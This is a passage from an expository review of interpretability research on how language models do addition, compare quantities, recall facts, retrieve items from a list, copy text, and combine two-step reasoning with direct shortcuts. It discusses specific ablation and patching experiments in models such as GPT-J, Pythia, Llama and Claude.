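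The heuristics are probably additive, then, and look partly redundant only because the test measured accuracy. A second experiment supports this: when the researchers removed neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt together, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number from heuristics that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that apply brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

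Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, the wrong answers had more neurons whose rules covered the input, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. Counting the rules that cover an input is therefore a poor way to predict whether the model will get it right.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began from the other end, with how models represent numbers. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regularities in the residual stream. Part of the representation grows steadily with the number. Other parts repeat, most clearly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Together with a slower cycle of 100, this gives a formula for the code of a number $a$:

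$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big],$$

with periods $T_1, \dots, T_4$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the model's residual stream (the superscript $T$ just turns the list into a column). With a single period, a number that counts upwards would go round a circle while moving steadily along a line, like a point on a spring, so the researchers call the whole code a helix.

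Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, a method known as the "Clock" algorithm. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 6 tenths of a turn, or 216°, and 59 is at 9 tenths, or 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95.

The model stores cosines and sines, though, and adding two cosines doesn't give the cosine of the sum. For that one needs the identity

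$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

together with a similar one for the sine. With α = 216° and β = 324°, the right-hand side is (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1, which is indeed the cosine of 180°. The method thus requires the network to multiply something about one number by something about the other.

Why use several circles when the one of period 100 already has a separate place for every number from 0 to 99? *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this with a small transformer that learned to do addition on a clock face. On a single circle, if the right answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also get high scores. Suppose that each circle gives a candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/T)$, and that the model adds up the scores. For 36 + 59:

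| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 85 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |

The large circle barely distinguishes 95 from 94, but the small ones do so easily. For 85 it is the other way round: only the large circle counts against it. This closely resembles the division of labour in Claude, with the large circle supplying the rough size and the small ones the last digit. (The equal weights are an assumption. In GPT-J the slower cycles have larger magnitudes, which would help to keep 85 and 95 apart.)

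To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the first number changed, then restored the code for the original number and measured how much the original answer's logit rose. Restoring the whole residual stream at that token raised the logit by up to 8.34. Restoring only the nine-part helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary and 3.09 for a polynomial. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting the whole residual stream at that token.

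They then followed the helix through the model. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the codes for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 mainly convert that code into logits. GPT-J could answer 80% of the prompts with just 1% of the neurons. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from periodic formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

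Kantamneni and Tegmark could see the codes for 36 and 59 go in and the code for 95 come out, but they couldn't isolate the central step, the multiplication that the identity requires. There are other ways to do this step. Some small transformers, for instance, add on circles by a method that other researchers have named the "Pizza" algorithm. The code for the sum also had less causal influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They suspect that its different MLP design is the reason, and they allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

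### Circles that repeat one another

More recent work on Llama 3.1 8B gets closer to the missing step. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from a company that specialises in interpretability, describes an "addition module" that solves several small problems in parallel, one for each circle. For 36 + 59, these include:

| | 36 | 59 | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
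| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

On the circle of period 5, 1 + 4 makes 5, which is the same place as 0. On the circle of period 10, 6 + 9 makes 15, which is the same place as 5.

These three results overlap. A number that ends in 5 is odd and divisible by 5, so the third row determines the other two. Those two together also determine the third, because 5 is the only odd digit divisible by 5. A model with perfectly precise circles could therefore drop either the period-10 circle or the other two and still compute the last digit. With a perfectly precise circle of period 100, it could drop all three. Goodfire leaves open why the extra circles exist, but suspects that large circles are too imprecise to separate neighbours such as 16, 17 and 18.

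*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Goodfire's account, tests what one of the small circles contributes. The researchers identified 28 neurons that account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition and sorted them by period. Of the two neurons with period 2, one responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Removing just these two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. The circles therefore carry overlapping information, but their effects on the answer add up.

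The 28 neurons are 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, but removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept them and removed all the others, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the selection had missed some neurons with long periods.

Within each group, every neuron pushes the code for the sum in a certain direction on the circle, and the combined push points to the right answer. Each neuron in this model also multiplies two readings of its input. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the first number and the other mainly from the second. Multiplying these readings is at least the right kind of operation for the trigonometric identity. But on plain addition, both readings already mix the two numbers, so the exact step is unclear here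 too.

Llama uses the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It turns August into 8, computes 14, and then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often answered "14" and sometimes "114". The two numbers have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100, so those positions alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

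The same technique separates two possible causes of error. The model gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". On the month questions it got wrong, copying out the internal sum produced the correct number 63% of the time, so the addition had often worked and the conversion into a month had failed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% when the test included sums up to 96. Adding and converting are complementary steps here, and accuracy on the whole task is a poor measure of either.

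### Two mechanisms, or two descriptions of one?

The heuristics and the Clock are probably part of the same mechanism, although they sound like rival accounts and Nikankin and colleagues present the heuristics as evidence that models use no robust algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and both found that a small set of MLP neurons does most of the computation.

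The heuristics and helix accounts differ largely in which part of the model they examine. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that reads the period-10 circle and responds at the position for 5 a heuristic for results that end in 5. A neuron that responds along a stretch of the period-100 circle is a range heuristic. In GPT-J, the later MLPs read the code for the sum and raise the matching logits, as a direct heuristic does. The 28 neurons in Llama illustrate the connection best, because each follows a simple periodic rule and together they produce a position on each circle. Queloz and Beckmann cite both studies as evidence that large models hold numbers on several circles at once.

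In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe a precedent from a different counting task. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text so that it can break the line in the right place. They found ten sparse features, each active over a certain range of counts, and a twisting curve in six dimensions along which the counts from 1 to 150 lie. The features are spaced along this curve, and the two or three active at any moment locate a point on it fairly accurately, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation.

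The helix-deletion experiment also suggests that the heuristics depend on the helix. Deleting the helix reduced GPT-J's performance on addition about as much as deleting everything at that token. If the heuristics could work without the helix, GPT-J should have kept some of its ability to add.

However, the match is incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and some of their rules, such as the one for two identical numbers, don't obviously correspond to positions on a circle. Claude has features for sums that begin with certain digits, which periodic formulas don't capture either. The periodic formulas for GPT-J's neurons left about a quarter of the performance unexplained. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary for integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably use some other structure for those operations.

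Feucht and colleagues could change the month that Llama named by moving its internal sum to a new position on the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. They take this as a sign that changing the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. The evidence suggests that most of the heuristics and the Clock are the same computation at two levels of detail, and that some additional rules also contribute. No experiment has yet measured how much of the right answer's logit comes from those additional rules. A firmer conclusion would need that measurement and an agreed test for when two mechanisms are the same.

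### Symbols, words and code

Models often solve a calculation in one format and fail on it in another. Llama-3-8B gets 97% of a set of multiplications right when they appear as Python code, 75% as bare symbols and 65% as word problems. The model could be switching between mechanisms, with a separate one for each format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this idea on three Llama models. They ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer in each format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

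The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and shrank as lower-ranked ones were added. So the formats seem to share a core set of neurons, with other neurons more specific to a format. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect. With the attention heads and earlier layers intact, keeping only a few hundred shared neurons in each of the later MLPs was enough to preserve nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction.

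Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model solved when they were written as code or as a word problem but got wrong when they were written as bare symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that such failures come from different activations in one shared circuit.

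That conclusion goes a little too far, because the experiment shows that the two formats share the neurons that express the answer but not whether they share the ones that calculate it. The answer becomes readable in Llama-3-8B at around layer 19, and the copied activations come from layer 16 onwards, so many of them already contain the result of the successful calculation. Copying them would correct the error even if the two formats had used quite different mechanisms up to that point.

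The shared neurons also may not do the same thing in each format. When the researchers sorted them into families of heuristics, only 30.6% received exactly the same labels in all three formats, averaged over the four operations. For addition, the figure was 53.9%. These figures are low partly because exact matching is a strict standard. A neuron can have several labels, and the labels overlapped a good deal even where they didn't match exactly. Still, the same neurons recur across formats more consistently than their labels do.

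### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

In addition, vague rules can combine into an exact answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a task where they often don't. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. On a logarithmic scale, the exact answer is the sum of two differences:

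$$\underbrace{\log r_1 - \log r_2}_{\text{numbers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log s_1 - \log s_2}_{\text{units}},$$

where $r$ is the number and $s$ the size of the unit. The first quantity is larger if the total is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m (with logarithms to base 10), the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units −2, for a total of −0.04. So 1.2 m is larger, but only just.

The models did well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer, using different sets of clues. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths, where 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

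| Clues | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The crudest cues predict the model's answers best, especially in close cases. The model behaves as if it mostly relied on two yes-or-no cues, whether a quantity has the larger number and whether it has the larger unit, and weighed them against each other. When the larger number comes with the larger unit, the cues reinforce each other and the answer is easy. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the cues oppose each other, and the correct answer depends on how much larger the number and the unit are, which yes-or-no cues leave out.

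The researchers backed this up by searching the model's activations for directions that represent the number difference and the unit difference, then replacing both differences with values from other prompts. This changed the model's answers as predicted more often than replacing the two quantities on a common scale did. But the common-scale interventions also worked more often than chance, so the models seem to convert the quantities to some extent. Sasaki and colleagues don't rule out other explanations, and the models may well partly convert the quantities while also using the two cruder cues.

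## Recalling facts and retrieving items from the context

Language models recall facts much as they add 36 and 59, by combining several contributions that are each compatible with many answers but overlap on the right one. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Summing Up The Facts* for prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts about ten kinds of fact and studied them mainly in Pythia-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

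Earlier researchers had found that the model looks up facts about the Colosseum as soon as it reads the name. MLPs in the early layers add "Italy", "Rome" and much else to the residual stream at the name's last token, before the model reaches the part of the prompt that specifies which fact to give. Chughtai and colleagues studied how components at the end of the prompt then turn this information into an answer.

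On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads, called subject heads, attend to "The Colosseum" and raise the logits of things associated with it. They do this almost regardless of the question, so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the landmark. Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and raise both sets of logits. The MLPs at the final token also raise many countries without favouring the right one.

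Only the correct answer gains from everything, as these invented contributions to three logits show:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 5 |

By themselves, the subject heads score Italy and Rome equally, and the relation heads score Italy and Spain equally. Their contributions to Italy's logit are additive, but a model with only these two kinds of head would need both to rank Italy first. Pythia, the real model, also ranks wrong answers highly, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

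As with 36 + 59, measuring the correct answer's lead over one fixed wrong answer can hide a mechanism's contribution. Italy leads Spain by 4 with or without the relation heads, and it leads Rome by 6 with or without the subject heads. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticise work on the Mary-and-John task because comparing the two names leaves out how the model comes to predict a name at all.

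### Splitting a head by what it reads

To sort the heads, Chughtai and colleagues used the fact that a head's output is itself a sum, with one term for each token it attends to:

$$\text{output}_h = \sum_j A_h(j)\, W_h\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the (normalised) residual stream at token $j$, $A_h(j)$ is how strongly head $h$ attends to that token, and $W_h$ is a fixed matrix. Each term contributes separately to the answer's logit. A head is a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's, averaged over prompts about the same kind of fact. It is a relation head if the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

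One mixed head shows why the split is useful. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the part of its output that comes from the relation raises "games" by 1.08 and "basketball" by 1.03. The part that comes from "Michael Jordan" is smaller but raises "basketball" more than "games", bringing the totals to 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games". An analysis of the whole head would show only these totals, not the two contributions behind them.

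But the token a head reads isn't always where the information came from. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one relation head favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation tokens. The researchers suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the athlete to those tokens. When they blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head went back to favouring the same set of sports for every athlete.

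### Removing one kind of component

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the logit. Chughtai and colleagues then removed only the direct contribution of each kind to the logits, one kind at a time. Ordinary ablation would have understated the effects, because later components partly compensate for the loss.

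They measured loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. Converted back into typical probabilities, the results for three kinds of fact are:

| | Intact | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Sport of an athlete | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
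| Main nutrient in a food | 20% | 1% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

For landmarks, removing the relation heads does the most damage, even though they barely help the model choose between countries. They seem to matter because they keep countries ranked above the rest of the vocabulary. They hardly matter for nutrients, so an average share such as 24% is a poor guide to any particular fact.

We also can't divide the credit by adding up the effects of the removals because, as with complementary mechanisms, the total counts much of the same loss more than once. The four drops for landmarks add up to 191 percentage points, even though the starting value was 60.

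Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training produces this arrangement because several shallow contributions are easier to learn than one precise computation with many steps. Raising the logits of some wrong answers also does little harm, because converting logits into probabilities exaggerates the differences between them. A lead of 4 in logits makes the right answer about 55 times as probable as its rival.

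The researchers don't claim to have found every mechanism, and they chose facts with clear one-word answers, such as the name of a sport or country. But they found the same three types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia.

### What later studies confirm and revise

Later work supports the idea that information about the subject and the relation reaches the end of the prompt separately. *Paths Not Taken*, a 2025 study of recall in several languages, blocked the final token's attention to the subject and relation tokens. It reports that recall dropped sharply in English and other languages when the block covered layers 10 to 20.

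Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell which of five relations a sentence expresses, using what each attention head adds just before the model names the second entity. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models, where guessing would give 20%. With only the part that each head reads from the last token of the first entity's name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore arrives from other tokens, as one would expect if relation heads exist. (Like the classifiers for carries, these don't show how the model uses the information.)

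Other details vary between models. In models based on Qwen, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token, which changes the account of how the model first looks up facts. The last step may differ too. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) studied facts that models learned in later training and traced part of their recall to MLPs in the final layers, which had to have been trained on the relevant relation. In Pythia, the MLPs at the final token did not favour the right answer. Models may store facts from later training differently from facts learned earlier, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

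The largest revision concerns redundancy. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to look up a fact about a subject. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only chosen layers process Merkel's name. The layers in between received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough. At each step, their search skipped as many layers as it could, to find a path with no unnecessary layers.

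The search covered 2,000 facts per model. The paths ended around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, and most involved several layers rather than a single layer that held the fact. When the search continued into deeper layers, it found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18, respectively. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path also worked when joined to the end of the other.

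"Different" here means only that the two paths are not identical, so they can share layers. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper layers to look up the fact in a normal run. An undamaged Llama has usually finished the lookup by layer 14, so the later layers may have nothing left to do. They can look up the fact, but showing that they normally do so would require a measurement in the intact model. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's latest state instead of activations about Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended around layer 18.

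### Sets of neurons that store the same fact

Hochman and colleagues worked with whole layers, but other researchers have looked for duplicate storage among individual neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. Suppose ten neurons appear to store a fact. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 has little effect on the answer's probability, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five lowers it a lot. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, in the biologists' sense of degeneracy, because each set may also store other facts, so deleting one set as a spare could damage the model's recall of those facts.

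Testing every subset of neurons would take too long, so the researchers looked only for pairs. They kept neurons whose removal did little harm, then kept pairs of these whose joint removal did a lot. They found such pairs in multilingual models and also in BERT and GPT-2, so the duplication doesn't come just from storing each fact once per language. But this search selects pairs by the same test that defines them, and searching through enough pairs is likely to turn up some that pass.

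The follow-up study gives more reason for caution about the original pairs. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, allowed sets of any size and grouped neurons by the strength of the connections between them. On GPT-2, suppressing both neurons in the older method's pairs lowered the answer's probability by only 0.9%. Suppressing some of the new sets for a fact lowered it by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%.

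Additive contributions probably don't explain this result, although they can look redundant when we measure probability. For facts with two sets, suppressing one set lowered the probability by 7.9% and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. If the sets simply added to the answer's logit, each removal would multiply the odds of the answer by the same factor. Removing both should lower the probability by about 15% if the answer started out improbable, or 20% if it started at 90%. A fall of 53% would require a starting probability of about 99%, which seems unlikely for GPT-2. This is a rough check because the published figures are averages. The evidence that these sets are redundant is therefore fairly good, but the new method also selects sets partly by their effect on the answer, so we can't use it to tell how common redundant sets are.

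### Three ways to find an item in a list

Often the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to find it. For example, a prompt might list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and then ask "What does Tim love?" Earlier studies, mostly with short lists, had concluded that models find the answer by its position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models use three mechanisms.

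The positional mechanism uses Tim's position in the fourth clause to retrieve the item from that clause. The lexical mechanism finds the clause that contains "Tim" and retrieves the item that goes with him. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the word "tea".

The question "Who loves tea?" shows why a model might use a pointer to the answer. Transformers read from left to right, so the token "Tim" can't contain information about the tea that comes after it, and the model can't find the name by searching for the one that goes with "tea". But the token "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". When the question mentions tea, the model fetches the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to the name.

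In a normal run, all three mechanisms lead to the same word. To make them disagree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream at the last token of this run into the run on the first prompt. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Answer in the first prompt |
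|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | Nothing that the model uses | tea |

The copying has to happen at the right layer. In layers 16 to 18 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the last token gathers the information needed for the search. Later layers then retrieve the answer.

However, "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the researchers might have copied a finished answer rather than a pointer. To test this, they replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which appears nowhere in the first. When they copied the activation at the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", which would be expected if they had copied a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it can name a food that is absent from the prompt.

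Blocking attention also separates the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. When the answer came first in its clause, the researchers stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier mention, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came second, they stopped the key word from attending to any of the listed items, and accuracy was still 90%. The lexical mechanism can start from the word in the question alone, but the reflexive mechanism must first retrieve its pointer.

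### How the mix depends on position and length

When the context has 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determines the answer almost alone if it points to the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, only about 20% of answers match its exact prediction. Many of the others come from neighbouring clauses, so the information about position seems to be only approximate there.

The other two mechanisms matter more in the middle. The reflexive mechanism dominates if the answer comes first in its clause, the lexical one dominates if it comes last, and both contribute if it is the middle item of three. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar patterns in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

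They also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 clauses. The positional mechanism stayed reliable at both ends of the list but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. This explains why studies with two or three items found that position was enough. When they added about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened, and information about position nearly vanished from the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. They suggest that this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

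To see how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple formula for the score $Y_i$ of the item in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The three mechanisms point to clauses $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the position. The other two terms each raise the score of exactly one clause, because $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

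The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma's behaviour on sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano", then tested it on combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ that they had held back. They scored the match between the predicted and actual probabilities from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical):

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
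| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Exact position alone does worse than treating every clause as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one clause and is often wrong. The comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 exaggerates how much the extra mechanisms add, since a good part of the improvement comes from allowing the position to be imprecise. The scores also compare averages over many runs in which the researchers had made the mechanisms disagree, so 0.95 is not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts.

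The formula adds the mechanisms' contributions, with weights that change along the list. This is a good approximation, but Gemma's logits also show some interaction between the mechanisms. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby clauses, the lexical contribution grows and the positional one shrinks. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to nearby clauses, the lexical contribution shrinks.

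### Copying tokens and copying words

Sometimes the model has to reproduce a whole passage from the prompt. Attention heads called induction heads, known since 2021, can do this one token at a time. If "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", when "w" appears again an induction head attends to the "ax" that followed the first "w" and copies it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy whole words, and called them concept induction heads.

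The researchers identified both types of head by activation patching. The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens and a multi-token word, then starts to repeat them. In the corrupt prompt, different random tokens replace the first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers copied each head's output from the clean run into the corrupt one, just before the word was due to begin again. A head that raises the probability of the word's *second* token is probably carrying the whole word. For token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. The two rankings of heads overlapped little.

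The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Models seem to gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, just as they gather facts about the Colosseum at the end of its name.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform, and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads of one type with averages. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

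| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Largely unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Much worse |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

A nonsense string has no meaning to carry over, so only the token route works. A French word and its English translation usually have different tokens, so the model needs the concept route to translate. An English word has both a spelling and a meaning, so either route is enough, and a researcher who tested only English words would conclude that neither type of head matters much.

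These experiments removed the two types separately. To establish strict redundancy, they would also need to show that English copying fails when both types are missing. They also measured accuracy only on the first token of each word, so they could have missed a partial loss.

Longer passages show that the routes are not fully interchangeable, even for ordinary English. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a literary sentence instead of copying it word for word. For example, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and reordered the final clause. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line equivalent instead. In the intact models, the token route evidently preserves the exact wording while the concept route carries the meaning. The effect resembles a form of dyslexia that Marshall and Newcombe described in 1966, in a patient who read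 "canary" as "parrot".

A further experiment tested whether concept heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and copied them into a run where it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the copied outputs changed which word it translated but not the target language.

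The division between the two routes is less sharp in some cases. Results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b when the researchers removed its token heads, and some heads in Llama-2-7b attend both to the next token and to the end of the word. The routes also separated less when every word was a single token, so that copying the next token also copied the whole word.

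## Multi-step reasoning beside direct shortcuts

When a prompt calls for the capital of the state that Dallas is in, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues drew the attribution graph for this prompt and found two routes to the answer. One takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The other is a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which the model could have learned because the two names appear together in many texts.

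On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features activate the features for saying "Austin". A separate connection runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

To check the graph against the model, the researchers pushed groups of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened those that promote capitals. When the researchers directly suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. So within the two-step route, the state and the kind of answer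 are complementary, much like the subject and relation heads that recall facts about the Colosseum.

### Swapping Texas for California

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The model presumably has no strong direct association between Dallas and Sacramento, so the new answer must have come through the state. The second step also worked for a state the prompt never mentioned, which suggests that the model has a fairly general way of getting from a state to its capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states worked too, but some required a stronger intervention.

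The swap doesn't measure the shortcut, though. Dallas is still in the prompt, so whatever the shortcut normally adds to Austin's logit, it still adds. The model says "Sacramento" as soon as the altered two-step route outweighs that contribution, and the experimenter chooses how strongly to alter it. Suppose the two-step route normally adds 2 to Austin's logit and the shortcut adds 3 (the numbers are invented):

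| | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 0 |
| Texas at zero, California at normal strength | 3 | 2 |
| Texas at minus its normal strength, California at normal strength | 1 | 2 |
| Texas at zero, California at twice its normal strength | 3 | 4 |

In the last two rows the answer changes to "Sacramento", even though the shortcut is the stronger route. Suppressing Dallas doesn't isolate the shortcut either, because both routes start there. A direct measurement would keep Dallas, remove exactly the information that Texas carries, and record how far Austin still leads the other capitals. The two routes would be redundant if Austin kept a clear lead, and additive if it kept only a small one.

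### Questions on which a shortcut fails

To find out how often models take two steps, researchers need questions that a shortcut can't answer. Suppose we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year was 1984 and the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model could get the answer from her nationality without working out the year.

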